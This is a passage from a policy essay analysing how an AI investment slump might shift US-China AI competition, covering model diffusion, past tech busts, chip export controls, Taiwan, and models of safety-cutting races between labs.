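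The effect would depend on what caused the downturn. China would gain most from an American credit squeeze, if its own banks kept lending and the technology kept improving. Weak demand would hurt exporters like MiniMax, though some customers would switch to cheaper Chinese models.

Catching up would also matter less to the armed forces than to software companies. Graylin reports that the American military can take more than 12 months to approve a model for sensitive work, and that it reportedly planned recent operations against Iran with one that was 20 months old. With delays that long, a three-month lead in models gives a military little advantage. Mahajan adds that the Pentagon's systems for using AI in logistics and command would survive a fall in Nvidia's shares. But the Pentagon relies on private investment to develop new models. CFR's *The AI Balance of Power* compares $109 billion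 of private American AI investment in 2024 with $3.3 billion of federal nondefence research in fiscal 2025.

### Would customers abroad switch?

Customers were already moving to Chinese models during the boom. Chatham House's *Low-cost Chinese AI models forge ahead, even in the US* (2025) reported more than 600 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen. By spring 2026, Graylin put the total above 700 million and said other developers had derived over 180,000 models from Qwen. Airbnb uses Qwen for customer service, and one American venture capitalist thought there was an 80% chance that a start-up pitching to him with an open model was using a Chinese one.

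Allison says Chinese models handle nearly two thirds of the world's AI use, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. That share is almost certainly too high for AI use as a whole. It resembles the Chinese share in rankings from OpenRouter, a service that sends developers' requests to many models, and those rankings leave out people who use ChatGPT or Gemini directly.

Even popular Chinese models bring in little money because their prices are so low. By Allison's comparison, output that costs $25 from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 costs about 28 cents from DeepSeek. If Chinese models produced two thirds of all output at DeepSeek's price and American models produced the rest at Anthropic's, the Chinese companies would collect about 2% of the revenue. That would leave them little income to pay for research, and they would earn nothing from people who download a model and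 run it themselves.

American companies might not leave poorer markets either. In a credit squeeze, with computing capacity scarce, they would probably serve their best-paying customers first, as Chatham House expects. But if weak demand caused the slump, they would have spare chips, and almost any price above the cost of electricity and staff would be better than leaving the chips idle. Last summer OpenAI cut the price of its fastest model for heavy use by 80% three weeks after launching it. A company that cuts prices this much in a boom is unlikely to leave whole countries when it has spare capacity.

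Even if Chinese models spread, Beijing would not necessarily gain much influence. Chatham House does warn of spying, hidden back doors and kill-switches. Beijing could cut off a ministry that depends on a Chinese cloud service, but it could not stop a ministry from using an open-weight model it had already downloaded. That model could still contain a back door, and the ministry would need Chinese help or a new supplier when the model became outdated.

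Chinese companies may also stop giving their best models away. Graylin says that they release these models for commercial reasons, such as attracting cloud customers or researchers, and that Alibaba is debating whether to protect its revenue instead. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November 2026 without releasing the weights, according to Bloomberg. A company short of money in a slump would have more reason to charge for its models.

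### Why share prices don't settle it

In 2026, China's STAR50 fell about 40% from its peak and the Nasdaq only 18%, the opposite of what we might expect if a slump hit America hardest. This is evidence that Chinese investors were not insulated, but it is little evidence of which country was gaining in AI.

The STAR50 has only 50 companies and had reached an extreme valuation before it fell, whereas the Nasdaq Composite has thousands of companies, so a fall in AI shares affects it less. Nvidia lost nearly half its value, a larger percentage fall than the STAR50's. Several of China's most important AI developers, including Huawei, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot, had no listed shares.

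Share prices also reflect expected profits, which can be low even in an industry where a country is doing well. CSIS reports that the total profits of China's electric-vehicle industry fell by a third between 2017 and 2024. During those years China became the world's largest car exporter. In January 2026 Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi were together worth $1.22 trillion, less than Tesla's $1.46 trillion, but few people would rank Tesla ahead of all four in AI.

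Share prices can fall sharply while production grows. In autumn 2026, South Korea's Kospi share index lost 14.5% in one week, its worst week since 2008, according to Globes. The country's exports so far that year were 57% higher than in the same period of 2025.

### Telecoms, 2000 to 2002

The telecoms bust is the best-known case in which Western companies collapsed and a Chinese one rose. Lucent and Nortel, the leading North American makers of telephone network equipment, had expanded to supply new operators that were building networks with borrowed money. Lucent had also promised to lend its customers about $8 billion to buy its products. When the operators ran out of money, Lucent lost the sales, and many of its loans were not repaid.

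Nortel's revenue fell from about $30 billion in 2000 to less than $11 billion in 2002, and the company went bankrupt in 2009. Lucent's workforce shrank from around 150,000 to 35,000, partly because the company had sold or spun off whole divisions. Lucent merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006. Meanwhile, Huawei grew into the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment, overtaking Sweden's Ericsson in 2012.

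Huawei's rise had started before the bust, though. Its sales grew roughly fivefold between 1997 and 2000, helped by plenty of low-paid engineers and a domestic market that overtook the United States in mobile subscribers in 2001. The bust hurt Huawei too. Its sales fell for the first time in 2002, and in 2003 its founder reportedly agreed to sell the company to Motorola for $7.5 billion, but Motorola's new chief executive dropped the deal. Large-scale state lending came afterwards, with a $10 billion credit line from the China Development Bank in 2004.

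Ericsson went through the same slump as Nortel and Lucent. It cut about half its workforce and had to raise around $3 billion from shareholders, but it remained one of the leading suppliers. Nortel also had an accounting scandal and Lucent had made bad loans, so the fall in demand was not the only cause of either company's decline. The bust probably led both to cut research and foreign sales sooner and more deeply than they would have otherwise. This sped up Huawei's progress but was not its original cause.

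American internet companies kept their lead after the dot-com crash. Amazon survived even though its shares lost more than 90% of their value, and Google kept growing and went public in 2004. They and their successors benefited from the cheap fibre-optic capacity that bankrupt operators had left behind. The crash weakened North America's position in telecoms equipment but probably helped the United States in internet services.

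### Solar panels, 2011 to 2013

In solar power, Chinese companies were among those that failed. European governments cut their subsidies just as Chinese factories were expanding, and panel prices more than halved in two years. Solyndra, an American maker with a $535 million federal loan guarantee, went bankrupt in 2011, and Germany's Q-Cells followed in 2012. Suntech of Wuxi, which had recently been the world's largest panel maker, defaulted on $541 million of bonds in March 2013. LDK Solar, another large Chinese producer, failed soon afterwards.

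China's solar industry did well even though some of its largest companies didn't. Other Chinese producers took over factories and staff, and banks and local governments kept many plants open. Suntech's shareholders were ruined, but its main factories kept operating under a new Chinese owner. Beijing also created a market at home, and annual solar installations in China rose from about half a gigawatt in 2010 to more than ten gigawatts in 2013.

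China gained more of the solar panel market in the five years before the slump than in the eleven years after it began. It made less than a tenth of the world's panels in 2005 and more than half in 2010. By 2021 its share was about three quarters, according to the International Energy Agency's *Special Report on Solar PV Global Supply Chains* (2022).

The stronger evidence that the bust had an effect is in polysilicon, the material solar panels are made from. China's share rose from under a third in 2010 to nearly four fifths in 2021. Low prices drove some foreign producers out, but in 2013 China also put duties of up to 57% on American polysilicon. It is hard to say how much of the gain came from the bust rather than the duties.

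### How far do these cases fit AI?

Cheap loans during a slump would help a Chinese AI chipmaker less than they helped Chinese solar companies. Solar panels are a standard product, and Chinese companies could buy the machines to make them from Germany, Switzerland and the United States. Export controls keep the machines needed to make advanced AI chips out of China.

In memory chips, companies that keep investing through a slump tend to gain when it ends, as Samsung did against Elpida. China now has two large producers, CXMT and YMTC, with access to state banks. If Samsung and SK Hynix cut their investment after a fall in AI orders, the Chinese companies could win customers for ordinary memory used in phones and computers. They would find it harder to compete in the most advanced memory for AI chips, because making it requires equipment whose sale to China is restricted.

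AI models are easier to copy than chips, and cheap models can replace expensive ones in many uses. Customers similarly bought Huawei's network equipment because it was good enough and cost less. But those customers had to pay Huawei, whereas anyone can run a free Chinese model on American chips in an American data centre, and the data centre's owner then gets most of the money.

Chinese labs closed most of the gap in model quality, and won most of their users, while American spending was growing at record speed. If they gain further ground after a crash, many people will credit the crash for a trend that began before it. Testing whether the crash contributed would require comparing the speed of Chinese gains before and after it. If the American lead shrank from 13 months to three during the boom, then to zero during the slump, that would not show that the slump sped up China's gains.

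### Other countries could lose more than either

The economies most dependent on the AI boom are those that export chips and other AI equipment to the United States and China. The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reports that the two countries account for more than three quarters of net demand for imports of these goods. If both cut back, the exporters would have few other large customers.

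The table uses Bank of America's figures for exports of chips and of computing and communications equipment, and adds the effect of a 20% fall.

| Economy | These exports compared with GDP | Lost exports if they fell by a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 67% | About 13% of GDP |
| South Korea | 20% | 4% of GDP |
| China | 5% | 1% of GDP |

The actual loss of income would be smaller, especially in Taiwan, because exporters import many of their parts and would stop buying them. But Taiwan would still have much more to lose than China. Taiwanese households held about 28% of their financial assets in local securities in 2024, so many families would lose savings while factories lost orders.

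The value of South Korea's stock market rose from $1.5 trillion at the start of 2025 to more than $5 trillion in the summer of 2026, according to Sharma. Bank of America expected profits at Samsung and SK Hynix to bring the government much more tax revenue. A slump would take away that revenue just as companies and workers needed help. It would also weaken two suppliers that American AI depends on, which could offset some of what the United States gained from importing less.

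Many other countries play smaller parts in the AI boom. Mexico assembles AI servers, Malaysia and Singapore host data centres, and Chile and Peru sell copper for wiring. In Mexico and Thailand, technology exports have been making up for weak demand at home. World trade grew by 8.3% between 2023 and 2025, but would have grown by only 4.6% without AI goods, according to *IMF flags risks from AI slump, West Asia war and rising debt*. Some companies abroad were already having trouble raising money in October 2026, when two Australian data-centre firms put their share sales on hold, according to the Bulgarian news site Vesti.

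War has made it harder for the Gulf states to buy cheap data centres and shares in AI labs. The IMF expected Saudi Arabia's economy to shrink by 3.3% in 2026, the United Arab Emirates' by 3.9%, and Qatar's and Kuwait's by more than 15%, according to The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth*. Their state funds still have large savings, but their governments may want to use that money at home. Abu Dhabi looks the most able to buy, because its economy has suffered less than Qatar's or Kuwait's and it already owns stakes in American AI.

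Most of Europe has missed the boom, as Sharma points out, so it has fewer exports to lose. The main exception is ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. European pension funds and insurers would also lose money on American shares. Mahajan worries that a crash would leave the European Union (EU) with less influence over AI rules, because there would be less new technology to regulate. But hospitals, banks and police forces would keep using the models they had, and the EU could still regulate those.

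Europe's best opportunity might be to hire researchers who lose their jobs in the United States. Foreigners on the main American visa for skilled workers generally have 60 days after losing a job to find another employer, change their visa status or leave. A European lab or university that could offer a salary and access to compute within that time might recruit researchers it could not have afforded during the boom. Similarly, when Nortel failed, Huawei hired a group of its scientists in Ottawa, including Wen Tong, who went on to lead Huawei's research on 5G mobile networks.

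China could gain researchers from an American downturn. About half of the world's AI researchers were born and educated in China, according to Graylin, and many of them work in the United States. If American labs cut thousands of jobs at once, some of these researchers would go home, taking knowledge that export controls do not cover. Chinese labs would need money to hire them, and if Chinese investors were also retreating, that money would probably have to come from the state or the big platform companies.

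## Would unsold chips weaken export controls and Taiwan's position?

China would gain much more from an American slump if Washington responded by loosening its export controls on chips. In *Thinking the Thinkable on an AI Market Correction* (War on the Rocks, 2025), Joseph Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council research institute in Washington, worries that a crash would put pressure on the American government to allow more chip sales to China, and perhaps to make concessions over Taiwan. Beijing claims the self-governing island, which makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. Webster doesn't claim that a crash is likely.

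His argument has six steps:

1. Demand for AI weakens, and cloud companies order fewer chips.
2. Chips go unsold, because manufacturers planned for higher demand.
3. Chipmakers' profits fall, and they press Washington to let them sell more to China.
4. Facing a recession, the US government wants a deal with China, and Beijing asks for chips.
5. Washington loosens its export controls.
6. Taiwan loses bargaining power because its chips are worth less, and Washington may trade away some of its support for the island.

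Weak demand and unsold chips are economic events, while the wish for a deal and the loosening of controls are political choices. Lobbying and Taiwan's loss of leverage are partly both, since falling profits or prices would start them but officials would decide how to respond. If demand fell and each of the five later steps had, say, a 70% chance of following from the one before, the chance of all five happening would be only about 17%. But Washington can loosen controls without a glut or a recession, as it did in 2025.

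### How a chip glut could start

Nvidia has to reserve components and factory time long before it knows how many chips it will sell. At the end of October 2026 it had promised to buy $390 billion worth, up from $119 billion six months earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. It expects to take $203 billion of that in the financial year beginning in late January 2027.

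Nvidia will need everything it has ordered only if its sales keep growing. It expects revenue of about $130 billion in the current quarter and a gross margin of 71% to 72%, so the products it sells will cost it about $37 billion. A year of sales at that rate would use up $148 billion of components and manufacturing, $55 billion less than Nvidia has promised to buy. Even if sales held steady, Nvidia would therefore end up with a surplus unless suppliers let it delay or cancel some orders. Nvidia forecasts growth of about 75% next year, which would use up the components.

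A credit squeeze could also leave chips unsold. Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products in the third quarter. Other customers, including neoclouds, bought $47.5 billion, nearly three times as much as a year earlier. If lenders cut off the neoclouds, hyperscalers could buy the spare chips, but only if they still wanted more than Nvidia could supply.

At the end of 2026, demand for Nvidia's chips still exceeded supply, according to Colette Kress, its finance chief. Nvidia reported that data-centre revenue had risen 110% in a year. Rents for its H200 chip had risen 160% since January, according to October figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. AI shares were already falling by then, so investors' doubts had not spread to the people renting chips.

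Memory was even scarcer. Global DRAM revenue rose 369% in a year to nearly $200 billion in the third quarter, while shipments grew only about 4%, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, so the average price must have risen to about four and a half times its level a year earlier. AI chips need a lot of memory, so the shortage also limits how many finished systems chipmakers can deliver.

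Forecasters disagree about how long the memory shortage will last. The research firm IDC expects no relief before the second half of 2028, even if AI cools, partly because buyers have signed multi-year contracts (Windows Central's *RAM costs have "decapitated" the low-end PC market*). TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm, expects memory prices to stabilise in 2027 and fall in 2028, when new factories open. In its pessimistic case, tighter export controls could reduce orders for AI servers and lower memory prices further, according to Tom's Hardware's *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*. The controls would then help cause the glut, which reverses part of Webster's argument.

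### Would Washington want to sell more chips to China?

Chipmakers lobby for Chinese sales even without a glut. In December 2025, when demand was booming, Nvidia helped keep the GAIN AI Act out of the annual defence bill. The act would have made chipmakers offer their best chips to American customers before selling them to China. The White House took Nvidia's side, while Microsoft and Amazon supported the act because it would have protected their supply, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia scores lobbying win as US Congress rejects chip export bill*.

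A glut would weaken the case against letting Nvidia sell chips to China. During a shortage, every chip sold to China is one that an American company can't have. Exporters who want to sell H200s to China currently have to certify that supply in the United States is sufficient, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. That should be much easier to certify in a glut, so Washington could approve many more sales without changing the rule.

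Unsold chips could also make the controls harder to enforce. If a neocloud abroad failed, its creditors would want to sell its chips quickly, perhaps to small buyers whom officials know little about. American investigators already suspect that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, diverted Nvidia chips to China, although Megaspeed says it follows the law.

Selling chips to China would do little to fix a serious glut. Records released by Representative Brian Mast show that the Commerce Department approved the export of 879,868 advanced AI chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to RadarOnline's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026), though some may not have reached China. At an assumed $25,000 each, the approved chips would be worth about $22 billion, and a 25% government share would bring in $5.5 billion. By comparison, if the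 four largest American hyperscalers halved their capital spending, they would spend $360 billion a year less.

The sales would also create few American jobs, because factories in Taiwan make most of the chips. Unemployment would matter more in a wider trade deal. Beijing could ask for chips in return for buying American crops and aircraft, whose producers employ many more voters.

It is unclear how much Beijing would pay for unsold chips. In September 2025 Chinese regulators told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Webster thinks Beijing wants advanced American chips whatever it says in public, but only until Chinese companies can replace them. He therefore rejects the industry's argument that selling chips would keep China dependent on American technology.

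### Controls loosened in the boom and tightened as shares fell

In August 2025 the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chip to China, and AMD to sell a similar one, on condition that the companies paid the government 15% of the revenue from those sales. In November it agreed to suspend, for one year, a rule that extended export restrictions to companies owned by blacklisted firms. In exchange, China suspended its new controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics (Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*).

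In December 2025 Trump approved sales of the more powerful H200, with 25% of the revenue going to the government. According to an expert Webster cites, the H200 has over nine times the performance that the controls allowed. The default at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, had been to refuse such exports. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that default with case-by-case review from January 2026.

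All this happened in a boom, so the US government didn't need a recession to trade chips for money or minerals. That supports Webster's low opinion of Washington's resolve. It also suggests that the glut matters less than he thinks.

By November 2026, US export policy was tightening. Since November 19, companies have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres anywhere that provide a large amount of compute to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100 or H200 chips (The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*). In the six months to May, Washington had approved more than a thousand times as many chips for direct sale to China, though some were less powerful.

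Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so a cloud company can't avoid the limit by splitting a Chinese customer's work across several sites. Data centres that already exceed the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the chips are for American companies.

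The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The law firm WilmerHale takes this wording as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule (*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). The Treasury chose tighter controls while share prices were falling in the autumn, although Webster's argument suggests that it would want looser ones, since it worries most about the economy.

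Congress was close to going further. On December 3, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to put three bills into the annual defence bill, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*:

- The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months.
- The Chip Security Act would require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad.
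- The Match Act would push allies to restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China, and let Washington impose controls on their companies if negotiations failed.

Congress still had to pass the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century. The White House had suggested changes to the three bills without endorsing them, according to *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026).

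This is weak evidence against a forecast about a deep recession, because there was no recession and buyers still wanted more chips than Nvidia could make. The tightening also had causes unrelated to share prices. Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* attributes the renewed push for restrictions to the Democrats' election victory and to the scandal over Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive.

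Nvidia also had little to lose in China. It made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips there in the third quarter, about 2% of its revenue, and had stopped selling H200s there. A company with unsold stock and falling profits would fight the controls much harder, and Congress might be more sympathetic if constituents were losing jobs. The events of November show only that a fall in share prices is not enough to loosen controls.

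### The opposite forecast

Chatham House thinks the United States might impose new controls on advanced chips after a crash, to reduce its rivals' technological advantages. If the US government could no longer rely on private investment to stay ahead, it could try to slow its rivals instead, and controls cost it very little because chip companies bear most of the loss. Chatham House doubts the controls would work well, because of smuggling and because they encourage China to develop its own technology.

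Both forecasts could come true for different products. Washington could allow sales of older chips to China while restricting the newest ones and the machines that make them. It was already doing something similar in May 2026, when it was approving H200 sales while BIS reminded exporters that Chinese-owned companies outside China also needed licences, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

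Four things would help to show which way policy was likely to go.

| What to watch | Late 2026 | What would make loosening more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Order backlogs | Nvidia can't meet demand | Customers cancel or postpone orders |
| Chip prices | Rents have risen, even for old chips | Rents for new chips fall for several months |
| Unemployment | No sign of a recession | Layoffs spread well beyond technology companies |
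| Congress | Democrats take both houses in January, and their leaders want strict controls | Lawmakers drop the new limits or let them expire |

Chip rental prices are probably the best early warning of a glut, since they can change within days. S&P Global Energy has started publishing them daily for four Nvidia chips. How long export controls last depends mostly on Congress. Hakeem Jeffries, who is likely to become Speaker of the House in January, supports the three bills. If they pass, Webster's scenario becomes much less likely for the newest chips in 2027. Sales of H200s and older chips would still depend largely on the president.

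### Would Taiwan lose its leverage?

Chips made up 13% to 15% of Taiwan's economy in 2023, and the industry directly employed about 317,000 people, or 3% of the workforce, according to Webster. The boom has probably made Taiwan more dependent on chips. The industry expected revenue of nearly $300 billion in 2026, over 40% more than the year before (Khaleej Times' *Taiwan chip industry sees revenue soaring 40% in 2026 despite headwinds* (2026)). The government expects the economy to grow 13.28% in 2026, its fastest rate in almost half a century, according to The Standard's *Taiwan's economy expected to grow at its fastest rate*. It still forecasts 6.51% growth in 2027, though it names wider American export controls as a risk (Infobae's *Taiwán prevé un crecimiento del PBI del 13,28% en 2026* (2026)).

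A slump would hurt Taiwan's economy, but cheaper chips might not reduce the island's influence in Washington. That influence depends on the harm that losing the whole supply would cause, which could be large even if buyers would pay little for one more chip. The Ukrainian site Glavcom reports a Bloomberg estimate that losing access to Taiwanese chips could cut American GDP by more than 3%, and that replacing Taiwan as the centre of production would take at least a decade. A stock of unsold AI chips would help data centres for a while, but it wouldn't supply the processors that phones and laptops need.

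Valuable chips did not keep Taiwan out of US negotiations with China either. In May 2026, during the boom, Trump said he was holding back arms sales to the island and called them "a very good negotiating chip" with China (Fortune's *Trump thinks Taiwan is a 'very good negotiating chip' with China* (2026)). A $14 billion arms package was still waiting for his approval in November, according to NDTV's *Taiwan 'Urgently Needs' $14 Billion US Arms, Says Deal 'Up To' Trump*. A recession could weaken Taiwan's position further even if its chips kept their value, because Washington would want more from Beijing.

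Other American support continued. Boston 25 News' *Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet* reports that an earlier $11 billion arms package was going ahead, that Taiwan had begun to receive long-delayed F-16 fighters, and that the two coast guards had patrolled together. Some of the delays may come from limited weapons production rather than bargaining with China. American law also requires the United States to help Taiwan defend itself, though it doesn't require sending troops.

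Webster thinks Taiwan should stress reasons for supporting it that have nothing to do with chips. The island has an important position in the western Pacific, and if China took it, many American allies would start to hedge between China and the United States. These reasons would still hold in a chip glut. But a president who cares mainly about trade may find them less persuasive than Webster does, and Taiwanese officials still use the chip argument. Deputy Foreign Minister Chen Ming-chi said in November that Taiwan "stands in the middle of the whole AI revolution".

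### What Webster would do beforehand

Webster's first priority is to pass the GAIN AI Act, which would let American companies buy advanced chips before Chinese companies can. This would help in a shortage but do little in the glut he fears, because American companies that already had all the chips they wanted would decline to buy more, and Nvidia could then sell to China.

His proposal to have Congress set a minimum level of restriction by law would work better. The president would need Congress's explicit approval to go much below that level, so the controls would stay in place if Congress did nothing.

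The AI Overwatch Act provides only part of this. The version that a House committee approved by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026 would ban exports of the most powerful chips to China and require licences for less powerful ones, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). A licensed sale would go ahead unless Congress passed a joint resolution to block it, which the president could veto. The ban on Blackwell-class chips in the later version could also end as early as mid-2028, when TrendForce expects memory prices to be falling.

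Webster also wants a much larger budget for BIS. In a glut, the bureau would need the money to check more licence applications and trace more second-hand chips.

Taiwan plans to raise defence spending from 1.9% of GDP in 2021 to 5% by 2030, and he would like some of the money to go on large numbers of small weapons. He also suggests that Taiwan use a wider range of energy sources, including nuclear power, and change the law that caps central government debt at 40.6% of GDP. In a chip slump, tax revenue would fall while planned defence spending kept rising, so the government might have to borrow the difference.

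## Would the pressure to race ease?

Whether an AI investment slump would ease the pressure to race depends on where that pressure comes from. If firms' competition for capital and customers sets the pace of AI development, a slump would probably slow it, because investors would stop paying for speed. If governments' fear of each other sets the pace, governments would probably replace much of the money that investors withdraw.

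AI development could also slow while the people building it had just as much reason to hurry. A government might be as worried as ever but unable to afford what private companies had been spending.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two "barely controlled" races, one among about five companies and one between the United States and China. Because Washington has chosen not to regulate AI, he thinks only money and physical limits, such as electricity and chip factories, slow either race. Capital markets would have to finance up to $9 trillion of capital spending in five years. To earn 10% on that, companies would need $900 billion of profit a year, which Ferguson says implies $2.7 trillion of revenue.

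If he is right about the limits, a slump would slow AI in a way that regulation has not. But he also thinks the contest between the superpowers makes the companies more ruthless. If so, one of the main reasons to race would remain after a market crash, even though the companies would have less money.

### The case that firms set the pace

Private companies pay for nearly all advanced AI in the United States, and China has not tried to match their spending. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin puts American spending at more than a trillion dollars a year and Chinese spending at $50 billion to $80 billion. If fear of losing drove the spending, the country that was behind should be trying harder to catch up. Graylin also mentions a Chinese food-delivery company that released a model close to the frontier. He believes it began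 as the founder's side project, which suggests it wasn't part of a state plan.

According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, China's main AI plan does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. In its latest five-year plan, China says only that it will "explore development paths" for AGI. Nor has Beijing pooled the country's computing capacity, as a serious state effort to build AGI would require. A secret programme is possible, but a large one would need chips that China is short of.

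Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three competing labs during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing labs get through this period in 18 months. A common rule on how much compute each lab uses to make models more capable would lengthen it to 69 months. Labs race because arriving early improves their chance of winning a commercial prize, and because each bears only part of the danger its speed creates.

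Gan finds that the prize matters more. If full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, removing the contest for the prize first closes over 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. If that chance is 25%, it closes 69%. When Gan averages over both orders in which the two causes can be removed, the contest's share falls to 65% and 44%, respectively. More labs also make each lab race harder, so a slump that left fewer of them should ease the pressure to race.

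These results assume that racing labs put half their compute into research. Impatience and shared danger are too weak to explain that much research, so Gan sets the strength of the commercial contest to account for the rest. Pressure from governments, which the model omits, could also account for some of it.

Gan's equations also allow a rough comparison between a lack of money and an agreement. The 18-month estimate is based on compute doubling every six months. If compute stopped growing at the start and labs otherwise behaved the same, the takeoff period would last about 32 months. That is a large delay, but less than half as long as the delay the common rule would produce.

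### The case that states do

Export controls are good evidence that governments have fears of their own, because the controls cost American chip companies sales. Transformer links them to Biden officials who believed that the first country to reach AGI might gain lasting dominance. President Trump talks about AI in similar terms. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," he said in September 2026, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. (His administration now uses "super intelligence", or SI, as its official term for AI.)

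Some lab leaders also say that China stops them from slowing down. Graylin told the Council on Foreign Relations that he had seen Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic make this argument in an interview. He called it "complete BS", saying that China already regulates AI more than Europe does and has checked 700 or 800 models before release. But he also said that these rules had not slowed Chinese companies much. The rules show that Beijing is willing to regulate AI, but not that it is willing to develop it more slowly.

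Officials' fears did not seem to follow share prices in 2026. On November 20, the day the Nasdaq fell 5.3%, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is what the state explanation predicts, although one interview is weak evidence and a six-week fall is not a depression.

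### Companies helped to create the fear

The two explanations are hard to separate because companies have spent years telling officials that America is in a race with China. In 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper ad telling Trump that America "must win the AI war".

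Companies have used the same argument against regulation. Opponents of a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's advice on the government's AI action plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including in every policy proposal. Transformer accepts that some people making this argument believe it.

A slump would give AI companies more reason to warn about the race with China. A profitable company can use the race to argue against rules it dislikes, while one running out of money could also use it to seek the government contracts, guarantees or cheap loans it needs. Officials could therefore hear more warnings about the race between states even as the race between companies weakened.

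Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official now at Stanford University, doubts that there is a single race to win. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), he argues that the two countries compete over advanced models, computing infrastructure, technical standards and the use of AI in robots, factories and weapons. Each could end up leading in different areas. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, he and Jim Mitre count at least five races, including one to bring AI into national security organisations and another to bring it into the economy.

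An investment slump would probably slow the training of frontier models first, because training is the most expensive part of the competition. Armies and factories could keep adopting existing models, and some of the rivalry between states might shift to adoption.

Kahl's view also implies that finishing first matters less. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, go further and argue that the race with China is not worth running. But if Washington and Beijing both think that the winner takes everything, they have a reason to race even if Kahl is right.

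### How fewer teams could be more dangerous

If a slump left fewer labs, they might be less tempted to cut corners on safety, but their owners might be more hostile to one another. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) provides a simple way to compare these effects.

In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between zero and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, it has an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of causing a disaster.

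A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, and that all *n* teams have chosen the same safety level, *s*. One team then considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount, *d*:

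- Its chance of winning rises by *d*/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the team expects to gain *s* × *e* × *d*/µ.
- It already had a 1/*n* chance of winning. In that case it has made a disaster more likely by *d*, so it expects to lose *d*/*n*.

Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at *s* = µ/(*e* × *n*). The risk of disaster is then:

1 − µ/(*e* × *n*)

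If µ is at least as large as *e* × *n*, the teams choose complete safety and the risk is zero.

Suppose µ is 1 and five commercial labs compete with an enmity of 0.3, meaning they would rather win but would accept another lab's success. Five times 0.3 is 1.5, so the risk of disaster is 1 − 1/1.5, or 33%. A slump then reduces the five labs to two, one controlled by the US government and the other by the Chinese government. If enmity doubles to 0.6, the risk falls to 17%. If it triples to 0.9, the risk rises to 44%. At an enmity of 0.75, the risk stays at 33% because the increase in enmity offsets the reduction in the number of labs.

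What the teams know about each other also matters. The table applies the paper's formulas to the same three cases.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five labs, enmity 0.3 | 33% | 62% | 51% |
| Two state labs, enmity 0.6 | 17% | 58% | 48% |
| Two state labs, enmity 0.9 | 44% | 65% | 63% |

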